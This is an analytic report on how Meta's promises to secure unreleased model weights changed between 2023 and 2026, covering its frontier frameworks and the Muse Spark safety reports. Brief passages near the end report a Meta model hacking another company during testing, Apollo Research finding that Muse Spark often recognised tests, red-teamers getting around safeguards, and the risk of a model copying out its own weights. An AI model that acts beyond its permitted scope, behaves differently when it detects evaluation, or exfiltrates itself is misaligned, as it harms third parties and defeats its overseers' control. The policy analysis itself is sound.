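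Companies that keep their best models closed have faced similar criticism. A critic writing on the blog ailabwatch objected in 2025 that leading developers were planning only SL3 to SL4 for powerful AI. The critic found OpenAI's published standard too vague to place with confidence. Google DeepMind recommended levels up to about SL4 without committing to them, and Anthropic's standard excluded many insiders, and states that specifically target the company, from the threats it covered. The critic worried most about AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because a developer whose rivals can immediately steal such a system cannot slow down for safety without falling behind. The critic acknowledged that SL5 was not yet necessary and that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. These criticisms concern published plans, so actual security could be better or worse.

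In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Work on SL5 has since begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft, covers buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. According to the draft, companies must start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

People still disagree about how much such protection is worth. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. Yet the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, which suggests that a would-be thief could often wait and download a comparable model instead. Both could be true if AI starts to accelerate its own development, because a lead of a few months would then matter far more.

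An open-weight developer needs SL4 or SL5 only for a model it is unwilling to publish. But it must start building that protection before it has such a model, because the work takes years.

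## How Meta's weight-security promises changed in 2025 and 2026

In its 2023 submission, Meta promised the same protection for every unreleased frontier model. In 2025 it began to set the protection according to how dangerous it judged each model to be. It had agreed to a similar approach in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies that signed said they would define in advance what level of risk was intolerable and how they would stay below it, including by securing unreleased weights.

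Meta published its thresholds in February 2025 as the *Frontier AI Framework*. A second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced it on 7 April 2026.

### Security and release rules at each level of risk

Both versions have three levels of risk. Meta assigns a model's level based on how much the model could help bring about a "threat scenario". In one scenario, a small and fairly unskilled group uses a model to complete the laboratory work for a chemical or biological weapon.

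| Level | Security in 2025 | Rule in 2025 | Security in 2026 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access for "a small number of experts"; protection against hacking and exfiltration, within limits | "Stop development" | Heightened access controls against tampering and exfiltration, within the same limits | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | Access for "a core research team"; protection against hacking and exfiltration | "Do not release" | Heightened access controls; protection against tampering and exfiltration | "Deploy with mitigations" |
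| Moderate ("or lower" in 2026) | Depends on the release strategy | "Release" | Depends on the deployment strategy | "Deploy" |

Meta's 2026 rules sound much looser than its 2025 rules partly because the labels changed. In 2025, Meta already told staff to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, presumably so that it could then release the model. It also allowed work on a critical model to resume once someone found adequate safeguards. Under the 2026 rules, Meta still may not deploy a high-risk model until it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate.

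In 2025 Meta's default was to stop until it had safeguards, but now it may proceed if it has them. Meta acknowledged in its change log that every level now lets it proceed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, reports one reviewer's view that Meta had "backslided on pause commitments". The experts found the same retreat at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

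Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. In 2025 a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without it. Under the 2026 thresholds, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so. Critics had worried that Meta would dismiss a danger because a rival's model already posed it. Meta now compares most outcomes with what people could do without general-purpose AI, although it still lets the control groups in its experiments use existing AI models.

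Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous". That is a fair description of how it identifies which models need safeguards, but less so of the steps that follow, which now depend entirely on Meta's own judgment of whether the safeguards work.

Meta's new wording is vaguer about who can access the weights. The earlier phrases "a small number of experts" and "a core research team" gave outsiders at least a rough idea. Meta now calls its controls "heightened" but has not described the normal level they exceed. However, its commitments now cover tampering, which its 2023 promise did not, and it has named the officials responsible, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

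The 2025 version got a mixed reception. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called it "a refreshing concession" that Meta now accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release, but found "concerning omissions and ambiguities". Aidan O'Gara, in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, welcomed a stronger commitment than expected but doubted that "high" and "critical" really differed. Version 2 partly addresses that doubt by distinguishing the two mainly by whether the danger begins at deployment or during development.

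### "Commercially practicable"

In 2025 Meta promised to prevent hacking and exfiltration of critical models' weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", and it kept that phrase in 2026. Neither version has such a limit for high-risk models, so the weaker promise applies to the more dangerous models.

"Technically feasible" is a reasonable condition, since no company can guarantee it will stop every foreign intelligence service. Critics objected to "commercially practicable", arguing that Meta decides what is practicable for its business and so has promised to protect the weights only when that is in its interest.

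This objection seems mostly right. Every company has a security budget, and Meta was at least open about having one. But Meta could have named a minimum level of security that applies whatever the cost, or let someone outside the company decide what is practicable. Under the promise as written, Meta could skip almost any expensive measure and still be in compliance.

The limiting phrase also covers slightly more in version 2. In 2025 it came after the words about hacking and exfiltration, so it arguably did not apply to the restriction of access to a small number of experts. In 2026 access controls are the only security measure for critical models, and the phrase applies to them.

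### Tight access and active development

Meta said in version 2 that it treats critical models differently because the security they need is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". That security includes "strictly scoping down access to model weights", but development requires a broader team to work with the model. Meta therefore promised to continue developing such a model only after safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

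This admission is useful because it implies that many people can normally reach the weights of a model in development. The 2023 rule on access would not have prevented that, because even a hundred engineers would all satisfy it if they needed the weights for their jobs.

But Meta probably overstated the conflict. Many people can work with a model without being able to copy its weights, for example by sending it requests through an internal interface. Anthropic's two-party control, under which a colleague must approve each request for access, also lets a large team keep working. Such measures slow people down, and some jobs, such as changing the training code, are hard to do through an interface. Even so, developers have many options between giving the whole team open access and limiting access to a handful of experts.

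### The baseline, and which models it covers

In Version 2, Meta also said that it maintains "a baseline of controls" to protect the weights of the frontier models it releases from exfiltration or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but it did not list the controls. Read literally, the baseline does not cover models that Meta trains but never releases, although the rules for high and critical models would still apply to them.

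Meta was more specific about its tests than about weight security. A model counts as moderate risk or lower for the two main hacking outcomes if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each challenge. Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard was a model refusing or answering safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions. Meta gave no comparable figure for protecting weights, such as a limit on how many people may have access or how fast data may leave its servers.

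Meta improved its definition of a frontier model. The 2023 promise covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and it was unclear whether that frontier moved. The 2025 framework was inconsistent. Meta wrote in one place that it covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and in another that it covered only those that exceed them. Under Version 2, Meta can no longer avoid its own rules by staying slightly behind its rivals, because the framework covers any highly capable general-purpose model that is likely to surpass Meta's own existing models in one of the risk areas, or that took at least 10^26 operations to train.

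Meta also replaced three kinds of release with five kinds of deployment:

- internal deployment, for Meta's staff only
- limited deployment, for a few vetted outside parties
- controlled deployment, for a small percentage of product users
- closed release, in Meta's products but without published weights
- open release, with weights that outsiders can download

Only an open release is certain to put the weights outside Meta. A limited deployment might do so too, because Meta did not specify whether the vetted parties receive the files or only use the model. The gated release of LLaMA in 2023 would probably count as a limited deployment, so version 2 does not rule out another release like it. Before an open release, Meta must now test what attackers could do by training the model further.

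### Muse Spark

Meta soon applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. It tried early versions on a small share of users, then released the model in its products in April 2026 without publishing the weights. When Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July, Meta again kept the weights private but also let outside developers use the model through an API, an arrangement that fits none of the five kinds exactly.

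The new definition matters for Muse Spark. The model scored 64.8 on AIRS-Bench, a test of AI research ability, while leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 74.1 and 78.5. It was therefore hard to call Muse Spark "overall more powerful" than the 2026 frontier, and on one reading of the 2023 promise, Meta would not have had to protect the model's weights. Version 2 covers Muse Spark because it was likely to surpass Meta's earlier models.

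Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and as moderate or lower after them. Some of these safeguards, such as the systems that look for persistent misuse, run on Meta's servers and would not affect someone who stole the weights. A thief could also try to train away the model's refusals. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It did test a "helpful-only" version without safety training, so it knows roughly what the model can do when it does not refuse, but not what it could do after further training on dangerous material.

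The moderate rating therefore depends on the weights staying private. It is also in tension with Meta's definitions. For chemical and biological risks, version 2 counts a model as critical if it could meaningfully contribute to a threat scenario even before full deployment, and gives weight exfiltration as an example. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to such a scenario if deployed without safeguards, and it is not clear why a stolen copy would contribute less. Meta could reply that theft is unlikely, or that the unskilled groups in its scenarios could not carry one out, but both replies depend on good weight security.

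The damage from a theft might still have been limited, because someone who wanted help with a chemical or biological attack could perhaps have downloaded an open model instead. In Meta's tests of the practical steps behind such attacks, Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats and 50.0 on biological ones, while an open model that Meta did not name scored 53.3 and 56.3.

### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark's weights

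Meta described its weight security in five short points, which are more informative than its 2023 answer.

| Meta's 2023 answer | Muse Spark report, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Environments secured to suit a project's sensitivity | A sensitivity score for each checkpoint, with stricter controls for higher scores |
| Access only for "those whose job function requires" it | Limited access, with controls on reading and changing the files; no rule on who qualifies |
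| Insider threat detection | Continuous monitoring for unauthorised access and theft; no separate insider program named |
| Physical security | Not mentioned |
| Nothing on where weights are stored | A central inventory of weights and their locations, with a process for finding unregistered copies |
| Nothing on tampering or incident response | Monitoring for tampering; tools to investigate and contain incidents |
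| Nothing on which attackers to stop | Staff who study attackers; still no statement of which ones the controls should stop |

The inventory may be the most useful addition, because Meta can't protect copies it has lost track of. Scoring each checkpoint separately also makes sense. The helpful-only version should presumably get one of the highest scores, but Meta did not give examples or say how many scores there are or what each one requires. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well a checkpoint must be protected, just as they couldn't tell what "appropriately secured" required in 2023.

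Version 2 required heightened controls for Muse Spark because the model was high-risk before safeguards. In its five points, Meta did not distinguish those controls from the ones every frontier model gets. Google DeepMind has been clearer. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from slightly above SL2 up to SL4.

Meta named no outside check of its weight security in this part of the report, so readers have only the company's own account. It did use outsiders to study Muse Spark's behaviour. The research organisation Apollo Research found that the model recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before, and an outside red team found several ways around the safeguards.

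Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has only two sentences on weight security, which confirm that the same five points still apply. But the new model was a more valuable target for theft. It solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test, up from 65.4% for the first Muse Spark, and Meta could no longer rule out that it was high-risk for cyberattacks without safeguards. Meta may well have tightened its security in response, but the two reports don't show whether it did.

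### Why Meta kept the weights private

Meta did not explain in its April announcement why it was withholding Muse Spark's weights. Safety could have been a reason, given the model's rating before safeguards, but a commercial explanation is at least as plausible. Vanian (2025) reported for CNBC in December that Meta's next frontier model, codenamed Avocado, might be proprietary. Meta was trying to keep pace with OpenAI and Google, and it had spent $14.3 billion to bring in the founder of Scale AI and a group of leading researchers and engineers. That spending gave Meta more reason to sell access to a model than to give it away.

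Meta continued to support open weights in public, though less firmly. In 2025 it wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In version 2 it dropped that sentence but still described transparency as a benefit of sharing weights, as long as the release follows the framework. Chen reported that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open later in 2026, but according to Kitson it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. This suggests that Meta now decides model by model, which makes its promises about unreleased weights more important than they were in 2023.

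### Outside grades and a hacking incident

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D+ overall in July 2026, up from a D, and moved it from sixth place to fourth. Meta received a C- for its safety framework. Reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling" but criticised its undisclosed thresholds and the board's lack of power over deployment decisions. The institute recommended that Meta set up audits of the framework.

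These grades are weak evidence about weight security, because the index's summary of Meta's safeguards covers refusals, monitoring and access for defenders, but not the protection of weights. The evidence also ends on 3 June, before Muse Spark 1.1. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that the French company Mistral thinks the index penalises open-weight developers. Mistral's objection has some merit, since one of the 37 indicators is about protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. But it does little to defend Meta, because the index's main criticisms of the company concern disclosure and oversight, which a company can improve while publishing its weights.

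In June, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta was hiring three founders of the security company Virtue AI to strengthen its security around AI agents. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) acknowledged that Meta had shared its preliminary findings, but argued that this and similar incidents at other companies showed the "potential risks of deploying pre-release models internally".

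Although this case involved a model attacking another company, not someone stealing a model, the same skills could threaten Meta's own weights. But in 2023 Meta wrote only about human insiders. In version 2, Meta recognised that a model might copy its own weights out during testing or deployment. Meta listed this as a danger that needs more research, so no threshold depends on it yet.
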